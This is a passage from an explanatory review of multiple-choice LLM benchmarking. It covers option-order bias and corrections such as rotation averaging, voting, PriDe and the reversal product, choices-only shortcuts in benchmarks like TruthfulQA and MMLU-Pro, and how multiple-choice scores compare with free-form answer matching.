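Khan and colleagues give an example from a small Qwen3 model with 4-bit weights. When asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, the model answered "A" in all four rotations of the options. A different option benefited from being labelled "A" each time, while the right answer, flashlights and extra batteries, received some probability in every position. Averaged over the rotations, its probability was 0.38, against 0.24 for the next option.

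Averaging over rotations also tends to raise accuracy. Across the 20 models that Zheng and colleagues tested on MMLU, it lowered RStd by 8.7 points on average and raised accuracy by 4.9. It changed about a quarter of LLaMA 30B's answers. Of these changes, 41% were from wrong to right, 24% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong option to another.

Averaging over rotations doesn't completely remove order sensitivity, because every rotation keeps the options in the same circular sequence. To measure what remains, Khan and colleagues averaged over the four rotations of the original order and, separately, over the four rotations of the reversed order, then compared the two answers. The answers differed on 19% of questions for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 15% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, compared with 42% and 28% when each answer came from a single order.

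*IJev* (2026) repeats the cyclic average for several rounds, which multiplies the computation by the number of rounds. It proves that the original order can't affect the answer if the model always returns the same probabilities for the same prompt. The answer can still flip if an interface returns probabilities that vary between calls. Later rounds can also reduce accuracy when the model's initial scores for the options are nearly equal.

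Averaging over a few option orders gives most of the benefit. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, averaging over two orders instead of using one raised the two models' accuracy by 3.5 and 3.2 points, and averaging over four raised it by 5.3 and 3.8 points.

The option orders may not need to be balanced. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade texts by choosing a score from a list, which is a multiple-choice task. They compared ten balanced orders, ten random orders and ten repeats of one fixed order. Scores from balanced and random orders agreed with human ratings about equally well. For the models that benefited from reordering, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave only 8% of the ten-order improvement, so the gain came from varying the order. But the models ran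 at temperature 0, so the repeats were nearly identical and had little random variation to average out.

### Voting

When an interface returns only text, the evaluator has no probabilities to average. They can still ask each question several times with the options in different orders, match each letter to the option it labelled, and take the option the model chose most often as the answer.

In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) corrected for option order by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each question about research papers three times, with the options in their original order, in reverse and in one rotation. If all three answers differed, Chauhan kept the one from the original order. On 50 test questions, the vote changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%.

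Chauhan introduced the vote because the model chose D on 22 of 50 questions, which looked like a position bias. But after the vote it still chose D 20 times and made only four mistakes in total, so D must have been the correct answer to at least 16 questions. Much of the imbalance therefore came from the benchmark. The experiment had no control with three runs in the same order, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gain.

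Voting can also produce a wrong answer. Suppose a model chooses the distance in three rotations of the seasons question and the tilt in one. A quarter of its single answers are right, but the vote is wrong every time. A vote over a fixed set of orders gives one answer per question if the evaluator breaks ties by content. The flip rate is then zero by construction, as Ok and colleagues point out, and gives no information about the model.

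Voting also ignores how confident the model was in its answer for each order. In tests by Khan and colleagues, though, voting and averaging over four orders were about equally accurate.

### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation") to get most of the benefit of rotations with little more computation than a single run. The method measures a model's letter preference on a small share of the questions and corrects for it on the rest.

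The method assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two parts:

P_observed(letter i | q, order s) = P_prior(i | q) × P_belief(option at i | q) / Z

The prior is the model's tendency to choose the letter, whichever option it labels. The belief is the probability the model assigns to the option being right, regardless of its position. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The prior covers letter bias and position bias together, so the evaluator doesn't have to separate them.

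To estimate the prior, the evaluator takes about 5% of the questions at random and runs all k rotations of each. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over the rotations, every option stands at every letter once, so the beliefs add the same total to each letter, and so does Z. Any difference between the letters' average logarithms must then come from the prior:

P_prior(i | q) ∝ exp[(1/k) × Σ ln P_observed(i | q, order s)]

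The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the letter's probabilities. The table shows this calculation with invented numbers for the question about Earth's core.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 0 | 0.18 (basalt) | 0.55 (iron) | 0.18 (magma) | 0.09 (quartz) |
| Rotation 1 | 0.18 (quartz) | 0.09 (basalt) | 0.55 (iron) | 0.18 (magma) |
| Rotation 2 | 0.33 (magma) | 0.08 (quartz) | 0.08 (basalt) | 0.50 (iron) |
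| Rotation 3 | 0.75 (iron) | 0.13 (magma) | 0.06 (quartz) | 0.06 (basalt) |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Prior (rescaled to add up to 1) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

This model answers "iron" in every rotation, but its probabilities still reveal that it favours A by two to one. The evaluator averages the priors from all the sampled questions. Every other question then needs only one run, after which the evaluator divides each letter's probability by its average prior. If the average is the same as in the table, the seasons question might come out like this:

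| Option | Observed probability | Prior | Observed ÷ prior | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. distance | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| B. speed | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| C. tilt | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.53 |
| D. brightness | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

The answer changes from the distance to the tilt because A led C by only 1.2 to 1, less than the two-to-one advantage that the letter gives. PriDe therefore mostly changes close decisions. In the original experiments, the new answer was usually the one the model had ranked second.

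With four options, PriDe needs an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 runs per question. For LLaMA 30B on MMLU, it lowered RStd from 8.5 to 3.6 points, almost as far as averaging over rotations did (3.2). Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, compared with 4.1 for the rotations. But PriDe raised RStd from 4.1 to 5.7 for Llama 2 70B, which was fairly even across the options to begin with.

PriDe applies one average prior to all questions, so it can't correct a preference that varies from question to question. A prior estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, but accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again when the type of question changes.

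### The reversal product

*Unveiling Selection Biases* proposes a method that needs no separate estimate of the preference. The evaluator runs each question twice, in its original order and in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities of each option:

score(o) = P(letter of o in the original order) × P(letter of o in the reversed order)

Each option's score is the product of its probabilities in the two runs, and the option with the highest score is the answer. In the seasons question, the tilt is option C in the original order and option B in the reverse order, so its score is the first run's probability for C times the second run's probability for B.

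Multiplying each option's probabilities from the original and reversed orders removes some letter preferences but not others. Suppose a model adds a fixed bonus to the log probability of each letter. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, and multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so every option receives either the bonuses for A and D or those for B and C. The preference cancels if the two totals are equal.

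| Preference | A | B | C | D | Total for A and D | Total for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer letters | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| A only | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

Averaging results over the original and reversed option orders removes a steady drift in preference from the first letter to the last. It does not reduce a preference for the first and last letters over the middle ones, because reversing the order only swaps the options at the two ends. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both A and the last letter.

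Ok and colleagues checked this by adding such bonuses to real models' scores on MMLU. Adding the drift changed none of the reversal product's answers, but almost all of the preference for outer letters remained. PriDe largely removed both. Models' own preferences combine these shapes, and on four-option benchmarks about half of a typical preference remains after the reversal.

The method still raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on all six benchmarks in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, by 2.3 to 4.6 points. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.8%.

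### How the corrections compare

In October 2026, Ok and colleagues compared PriDe and the reversal product on the same stored probabilities for up to 41 open models on ten benchmarks with four or ten options. The table reports four measures. A rank reversal is a pair of models whose order by accuracy changes between rotations. A stable wrong answer is a question on which a model chooses the same wrong option in every rotation.

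| Method | Placement range (points) | Rank reversals (share of model pairs) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in stable wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

Both methods roughly halve the placement range, but only the reversal product substantially reduces the flip rate. It stopped 15.9% of questions from flipping and made only 0.9% start. PriDe stopped 3.5% from flipping but made another 2.7% start, so the flip rate barely moved. PriDe narrowed the placement range because fewer of the flipping answers went to the model's favourite letter.

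This probably explains why only the reversal product reduces rank reversals. The correct answers stay spread over the letters in every rotation, so the gains and losses from a letter preference largely cancel. The ranking then changes mainly because individual answers flip, and PriDe leaves most of those flips in place.

A fall in the flip rate does not measure how much a correction has improved the answers, because some questions settle on a wrong option. Of the questions that the reversal product stopped from flipping, about 61% settled on the correct option and 39% on a wrong one. When a question settled on a wrong option, that option had already been the model's most frequent choice nine times out of ten. About two in five of the questions that became stably wrong had been wrong in every rotation anyway. On the rest, the model lost the right answers it had occasionally given. Accuracy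 still rose overall, but by less than half as much as the share of stable wrong answers.

Applying PriDe before the reversal product gives the narrowest placement range, because PriDe removes much of the preference that the reversal alone would leave. Rank reversals are the same as with the product alone. All these models answered directly with a letter, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

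### Reading the written answer

Some apparent order sensitivity can come from reading the model's answer from the probabilities of A to D at the first token. A model trained for conversation may begin its response with "Sure!", and those probabilities then have little to do with the option it later chooses.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, gave four chat models MMLU questions and told them to reply with a single letter. They compared each model's most probable first letter with the choice in its written answer, which they extracted with a classifier they had trained. The two methods disagreed on 10.2% of questions for Mistral 7B and 56.8% for Gemma 7B. Gemma's accuracy was 30.2% by the first letter and 50.8% by the text.

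For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, which had mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers showed less selection bias than even the PriDe-corrected first-letter answers. Mistral 7B's written answers were not less biased than its corrected first-letter answers.

Reading the model's choice from its written answer instead of the first letter removes a measurement error, but the written answers still depended on option order. The researchers shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of the chosen contents, which is zero if the model always chooses the same one. Gemma's entropy fell from 0.87 with the first letter to 0.56 with the text, while Mistral's was 0.52 with both.

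### Training and design

Developers can try to make the model itself less sensitive to option order, most simply by training it on each question with the options in several orders. Liu and colleagues note that developers have done this for decision models and for models that judge other models' responses.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, object that such training treats each order as a separate example, so nothing penalises a model for answering one way in one order and another way in the next. They instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and learns from the rewards they earn:

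1. A program presents each four-option training question in five orders, the four rotations and the reversed original.
2. The model writes several responses in each order, and the program translates the chosen letters back into options.
3. Each response earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with small adjustments for length and format.
4. It also earns a consistency reward, which is positive if it matches the most frequent choice across all five orders and negative if it doesn't match or if there is a tie.
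5. Training strengthens the responses that score above the average for all five orders, instead of comparing each response only with others in the same order.

The consistency reward could teach a model to repeat the majority answer even when it is wrong. The strength of this effect depends on the reward's weight. With a weight of 0.5, a right answer that disagrees with the majority scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a wrong answer that agrees with it scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The right answer gets a higher total reward at any weight below 1. But if the model never produces the right answer, the reward only pushes it towards one wrong option.

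The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models this way and tested them on each four-option question with the options in all 24 orders. They report that the models maintained their accuracy and showed much less selection bias than with earlier methods, including PriDe.

A designer can also build a model so that option order doesn't affect its answers. In Von 1.2, a decision model that Liu and colleagues describe, each option's tokens can draw only on the question and that option's own text, and the position count restarts for every option. This removed all flips on the model's order test. As with the cloze readout, the drawback is that the model processes each option without access to the others.

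Training and redesign are useful to people who build or deploy a model, but not to an evaluator comparing existing models, because a retrained model is no longer the one under test.

### Cost and access

Closed models rule out several of these remedies, because many companies' interfaces don't return letter probabilities. The table lists what each remedy requires.

| Remedy | Runs per question, four options | Runs per question, ten options | What the evaluator needs |
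|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling once | 1 | 1 | Written answers |
| Vote over three orders | 3 | 3 | Written answers |
| Averaging over all orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | Letter probabilities |
| Averaging over rotations | 4 | 10 | Letter probabilities |
| PriDe with 5% of questions | 1.15 | 1.45 | Letter probabilities |
| Reversal product | 2 | 2 | Letter probabilities |
| Order-robust training | 1 | 1 | The model's weights |

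An evaluator can approximate the probabilities by sampling many answers to the same prompt and counting how often each letter appears. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers per prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which removes most of PriDe's savings in computation. The reversal product could be calculated for a later version of the same model because OpenAI's interface had begun to return the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. *Unveiling Selection Biases* could not apply it to Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro, which returned only text.

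For a closed model that reasons before it answers, only shuffling and voting remain.

### What to report

An evaluator who combines several orders should say whether the score is the average accuracy of single answers or the accuracy of the combined answer. On MMLU, LLaMA 30B's single answers averaged 53.4% over the four positions of the correct answer. It scored 57.2% when Zheng and colleagues averaged its probabilities over rotations of the options before choosing an answer. The lower figure is closer to what someone who asks once will get, since the higher one requires asking four times. For comparing models, the average accuracy of single answers over balanced orders is the safer default, because it neither rewards nor penalises a letter preference and doesn't depend on a correction method.

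Ok and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate and the positional skew alongside accuracy. Even if a preference for A cancels out in the benchmark score, the skew matters, for example, to someone whose own questions tend to have the right answer first. Neither measure detects shortcuts such as choosing the longest option, because these work in any order.

The flip rate also needs a control that keeps the option order fixed over the same number of runs. On the MMLU questions that Ok and colleagues used, for example, GPT-5.6-terra changed 6.7% of its answers between two calls with different orders and 6.2% between two calls with the same order.

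For 1,000 four-option questions, the rotations take 4,000 runs. One of the rotations is the original order, so running that order four times in total takes another 3,000. If that is too many runs, the evaluator can run the control on a random sample of the questions and compute both flip rates on that sample. A row in the results table might then list 72% accuracy over four rotations, an 18% flip rate, a 6% flip rate over four repeats, and a positional skew of 0.10 towards A.

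## Finding the right option without reading the question

Sometimes a model can pick the right answer from the options alone. Choices-only accuracy is a model's accuracy when the prompt contains the options but not the question. If the k options reveal nothing about which one is correct, this accuracy should be about 1/k.

A model can find the right option without reading the question when the content of the options hints at the correct answer. This differs from order sensitivity and selection bias, in which an option's letter or position affects the choice. Shuffling the options or averaging over rotations does not help, because the content is the same in every order.

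A letter preference can still distort the measurement if the keys are unevenly spread over the letters. To rule this out, an evaluator can put every key at each letter in turn. If the content has no influence, the model is right with probability f_r, its selection rate for letter *r*, when the key is at *r*. Its average accuracy is then

(1/k) × Σ f_r = 1/k

because the shares add up to one. An average clearly above 1/k must come from the content.

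### What gives the key away

A model may pick the right option because it stands out from the others. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed Gemini 2.5 Pro four options without the question: car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. It chose the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. This was correct, although the question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

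Length and style can also reveal the correct answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the made-up answers in HaluEval QA average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The shorter answer is therefore usually correct.

Some distractors are variants of the key. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, quotes a Ukrainian exam question about what children under 14 may do on their own. The key is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". The resemblance suggests that one of the two is right, and a model that has learned the civil code will match "minor" to the code's wording.

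A model can also guess the question from the options and then answer it. For the seasons question, this would take knowledge of astronomy, whereas picking the shortest option takes none.

### Prompting with the options alone

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. The prompts contained only the answer options, preceded by 5 to 25 solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline, which is the score for always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest margin over the baseline was 33 points, for Llama 2 70B, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag.

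To test whether memorisation could explain the results, the researchers showed the models each question with four copies of the correct answer, or with blank options, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. None did much better than the baseline, so the models probably had not memorised the letters, but they could still have remembered the text of the answers.

In another test, Llama 2 wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. The researchers examined 43 ARC cases in which the model chose the correct answer to the original question and its invented question had an answer among the options. In 42% of these cases, the invented question meant the same as the original.

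Newer models do this more often. In the 2025 study, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 chose the correct option for 55.7% of the ARC questions. The researchers also read the reasoning that three of the models wrote. When a model guessed the hidden ARC question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where it chose the correct option and 9% of those where it didn't. However, written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

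### Training a classifier on the options

Prompting a model shows only the clues it already uses. To measure how much the options reveal to a model that has learned to look for clues, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and tested it on questions it hadn't trained on. The last column of the table corrects for lucky guesses with the know-or-guess formula, which makes benchmarks with different numbers of options easier to compare.

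| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy after training | Estimated share found without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Without this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. So the options contain more clues than an ordinary model uses, but developers who train a model on similar questions could teach it to use those clues, even by accident.

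GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag on which models are less accurate when prompted with the options alone. The trained classifier, however, did better on it than on the original, so cleaning a benchmark against one method can still leave many cues that another can use.

Distractors written by language models may make the problem worse, because their style can differ from that of a correct answer written by a person. For example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote up to six extra distractors for each question in MMLU-Pro. A classifier that recognised all of them would only have to choose among the four original options. This could explain why a classifier that doesn't see the question scores 41% on MMLU-Pro, close to the 39% it scores on MMLU, which has four options per question. The comparison is rough because MMLU-Pro also contains questions from other sources.

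A mix of human and machine writing can't be the only cause. For YourBench, a language model writes the entire question, including the correct answer, from a document, and the classifier still got 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU. Perhaps models phrase an answer taken from a document differently from the wrong answers they invent.

### The revision of TruthfulQA

Many of TruthfulQA's reference answers for its free-form task, both true and false, are paraphrases of one another, written so that graders would recognise more responses. The original multiple-choice version reused these answers, with one correct option and four or five wrong ones. It used cloze scoring, which never shows the model the options together.

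Evaluators later began to put the whole list of options in the prompt, which let test-takers use the paraphrases as a clue. For "Can water be turned into wine?", three options were versions of "yes" and one was "no". Since only one option could be correct, a test-taker could choose "no" without knowing anything about the subject. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, calculated that a test-taker using simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden.

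In response, Evans, Chua and Lin released a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question (*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, 2025). They chose each wrong answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in length and format.

Evans and colleagues also argued that models had not been exploiting the flaw much. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all scored higher on the new one. This is weak evidence, because guessing is easier with two options. By the know-or-guess formula, a model that knows 60% of the answers should score 80% with two options and 68% with five. Even if spotting the odd one out raised its score on the old version by 7 points, to 75%, it would still score higher on the new one. They still recommend the new version, since later models might exploit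 the old one.

The new version still has clues. Namjoo and colleagues scored each of its 1,580 answers on six measures of negation, hedging, word count, word length and variety of vocabulary. A simple statistical classifier used these scores to label answers as true or false and was right 68.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. Negation contributed most. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly to be expected in a test of misconceptions, where the right answer is often "no".

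Chandak and colleagues' classifier may have reached 83% partly by using knowledge as well as style. For example, a classifier with the relevant knowledge can reject the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis without seeing the question. The six surface measures contain no such knowledge, so they are better evidence of a flaw in how the options were written.

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs of answers that most strengthened the pattern, recalculating after each removal. With 476 of the 790 pairs left, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, and the ranking of 14 open models stayed nearly the same (a Spearman correlation of 0.915). The remaining pairs may still contain clues that the six measures don't capture.

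### Screening questions against one model

The obvious fix is to drop every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. Given only the options of each question, in eight random orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the correct one 38.3% of the time. It was right in all eight orders on 1,419 questions, while random guessing would achieve this on fewer than one question on average. Ovcharov dropped the questions that Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128.

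On the questions kept by the screening, Haiku's choices-only accuracy was 20.4%, which is below chance because the screening had kept the questions on which Haiku preferred a distractor. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the screening, still scored 51.5% from the choices alone.

To separate content from letter preference, Ovcharov calculated the score that each model's mix of letters would earn by itself:

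expected score = Σ f_r × p_r

Here p_r is the share of keys at letter *r*. The table shows some of the results, which Ovcharov collected in August and November 2026.

| Model | Choices-only accuracy | Expected from letters alone | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
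| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored above chance only because it answered "A" 92% of the time and A was the correct answer to 29% of the questions. Of the 18 models that had no part in the screening, only the top four in the table exceeded the expected score by more than 3.1 points.

With the question hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made some use of the options' content but also had a strong position bias. Ovcharov tested it on 400 of the remaining questions, putting the key in each of the four places in turn. Sonnet chose the last place 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy rose from 12.2% with the key first to 65.0% with the key last, and averaged 35.7%, above the 25% expected by chance. It avoided the first place just as much when digits or Cyrillic letters replaced A to D, so the bias was mainly towards a position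 rather than a label. These results don't show how often Sonnet favours the last place when it can read the question, since a model has less information to choose by when the question is hidden.

The exam questions and their answers have been public since 2024, so the models might have memorized them. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked the models for its exact wording. GPT-5.4 supplied it in 6.4% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.6%, and they were no better at choosing the correct answer on those questions. A more likely explanation is that stronger models know more law and can tell which option states a real rule, which is partly the knowledge the exam is meant to test. Without a human comparison, we don't know whether a Ukrainian lawyer could do the same.

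Rewriting the distractors didn't solve the problem either. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. This is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the options still carry information about the key, which Sonnet now tends to avoid.

Using options with no content of their own prevents models from identifying the right one without the question. In the four-option part of LEXam, options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% without the question, close to the 25% expected from guessing. However, few free-form questions would convert naturally into this format.

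### Do models use these clues when they can see the question?

High choices-only accuracy shows that the options contain clues, but not that a model relies on them when it also sees the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested for this reliance with a contrast set, which pairs questions that have the same options but different correct answers.

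The question pairs came from 7,611 questions in six datasets, mostly about commonsense and school science. A program searched for pairs in which each question's correct answer closely matched a wrong option of the other. It then gave both questions the same two options, the correct answer to each. In one pair the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is right for one question. A model that ignores the question and always picks "the sun" gets one of the two right, so it can't score above 50%.

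The finished set had 820 questions. If a model ranked high because of clues in the options, its rank should have dropped sharply on this set, but this didn't happen to any of the 12 models. When the models could see the questions, their rankings on the original and contrast sets had a Kendall correlation of 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that models don't reach high ranks just by exploiting the options.

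That conclusion is well supported for these models and datasets, but it concerns rankings. If clues raised every model's accuracy by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same but every score would be too high. Comparing scores on the two sets wouldn't show whether this happened, because the original questions had up to eight options and the contrast set has two. The tests also used open models from 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than those that now score highest without seeing the question.

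*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the options help when models can see the question. It merges the 20 options from five questions about the same passage into one list and asks models to match each question with an answer. A model that knows the answer can still find it, but one that had been choosing the least implausible of four options now has many more plausible ones to choose from.

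On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. When the researchers replaced the distractors with answers to questions about other passages, keeping the list just as long, every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary test, so the longer list did not cause the drops.

The loss also varied enough to change some rankings. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, one model fell from fourth to last of nine. On text benchmarks the order changed less, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

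These losses show that the contrast-set result doesn't prove that options add nothing to scores. They don't measure cheating from the options alone, because ruling out an option that doesn't fit the question requires reading the question and often takes partial knowledge. Weaker models seem to gain most from having only a few options to compare, even though stronger models tend to find more clues when the question is hidden.

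### What BenchMarker can detect

*BenchMarker* helps a benchmark's maker find questions to fix. It checks each question against writing rules, searches the web for copies of it, and looks for shortcuts in the options. To find shortcuts, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each choose an answer from the options and guess the hidden question. The tool counts it as a shortcut when a model chooses the correct answer but its guess doesn't match the real question, and takes a majority vote of the three models.

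On TruthfulQA, models found the right option without the question 83% of the time, but the tool flagged only 6% of questions because the guessed question usually matched the original. When the researchers removed the flagged questions from all 12 benchmarks they examined, the ranking of ten models stayed the same. The flagged questions weren't generally easier. On TruthfulQA, the models averaged 60% on them and 78% on the rest.

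The share of questions that contain clues is probably higher than 6%. A model may guess the question correctly and still choose the key because it opens with "no", which the tool would not flag. The model may also guess the question from memory, since the web search found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online. The tool can also overcount, because it counts a lucky choice as a shortcut when the model guesses the question wrong.

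The tool also depends on what its three models can detect when prompted. It flagged 12% of questions in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, although the trained classifier could exploit far more in MMLU-Pro. Its judge's labels for whether a guessed question matches the original agreed with human labels 82% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61). That is accurate enough to select questions for human review, but not to delete them automatically.

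## Whether multiple-choice results match free-form results

Evaluators who convert free-form questions to multiple choice usually hope that the multiple-choice score can stand in for the free-form one. This could mean that a model has the same accuracy in both formats, that models rank in the same order, or that each model gets the same individual questions right. One of these can be true while another is false, as in these invented results for three models and 100 questions.

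| Model | Right in both formats | Right only with options | Right only in free form | Wrong in both | Multiple-choice accuracy | Free-form accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 60% |
| Y | 30 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 65% | 45% |
| Z | 15 | 35 | 15 | 35 | 50% | 30% |

Every model scores 20 points lower without the options, but the ranking stays the same. The two formats give different results on 40 questions for Model X and on 50 each for Models Y and Z. Either format can therefore be used to find the best model, but Model Y's multiple-choice answer to a question about the seasons is almost no evidence of whether it can explain them.

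### Measuring agreement on individual questions

Simply counting agreements can make a useless grader look good. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth on 70% of responses. Chandak and colleagues therefore used Scott's pi, which corrects for chance:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of responses on which two grading methods agree. P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the methods mark shares *p* and *q* of the responses correct, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then

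P_e = m² + (1 − m)²

Perfect agreement gives a π of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The grader that marks everything correct gets −0.18. For Model Y, the two formats agree on 50% of questions, and the agreement expected by chance is 50.5%, so π is −0.01, even though both formats rank the three models in the same order.

### Answer matching on maths problems

In answer matching, a model answers without seeing any options, and a second language model, the matcher, compares its response with the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B's responses to the hardest level of MATH, where a program can determine the correct grade by checking whether two expressions are equal. They could compare the formats on the same problems because a multiple-choice version of MATH already existed.

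| Grading method | What the tested model sees | Agreement with true grades (π) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | Question | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | Question | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek V3 without the reference | Question | 0.72 |
| True-or-false verdict on every option | Question with one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | Question with all options | 0.26 |
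| Cloze readout | Question | 0.07 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters that was given the reference answer did far better than a judge with 671 billion parameters that was not. Of the errors in the multiple-choice results, 85% were questions counted as right under multiple choice but wrong under the true grade.

When the model had to judge every option separately, it got credit only if it accepted the correct answer and rejected all the distractors. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But agreement between the two methods (π) was only 0.43, so they often gave credit for different questions.

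The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matcher grades the same response that received the true grade, while multiple choice requires the model to attempt the problem again. A second free-form attempt might also succeed on different problems than the first, so part of the disagreement may not be caused by the options. The results also come from one model on one dataset.

Multiple-choice results err by overstating a model's ability, as one would expect. A model that can check any answer can solve a multiple-choice question by checking each option, but a model can also pick the best of four options without being able to tell whether a single answer is right.

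### Human grades on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond

No program can give true grades to answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded responses by hand. Using web search and calculators, they compared responses from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B with the reference answers, about 800 responses each for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They also judged whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. For the analysis, they kept the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both graders accepted.

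The larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 matchers came close. Judges without a reference agreed less with the human graders, and multiple-choice results agreed less still. This test slightly favours matching because the human graders also used the reference. A judge that correctly accepted an answer missing from the reference would be marked wrong, although the researchers tried to exclude questions where this could happen.

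Accuracy also fell without the options. On the GPQA Diamond questions that the graders had accepted, models scored more than 20 points lower, and the best one scored about 60%. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The best multiple-choice score on GPQA Diamond has since passed 96%, and the gap may differ for current models.

The ranking of 17 models also changed when they answered in free form. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. Some of the changes were statistically significant. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the proprietary models rose because their developers optimise them for chat, where users rarely supply a list of options.

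### What the two formats cost

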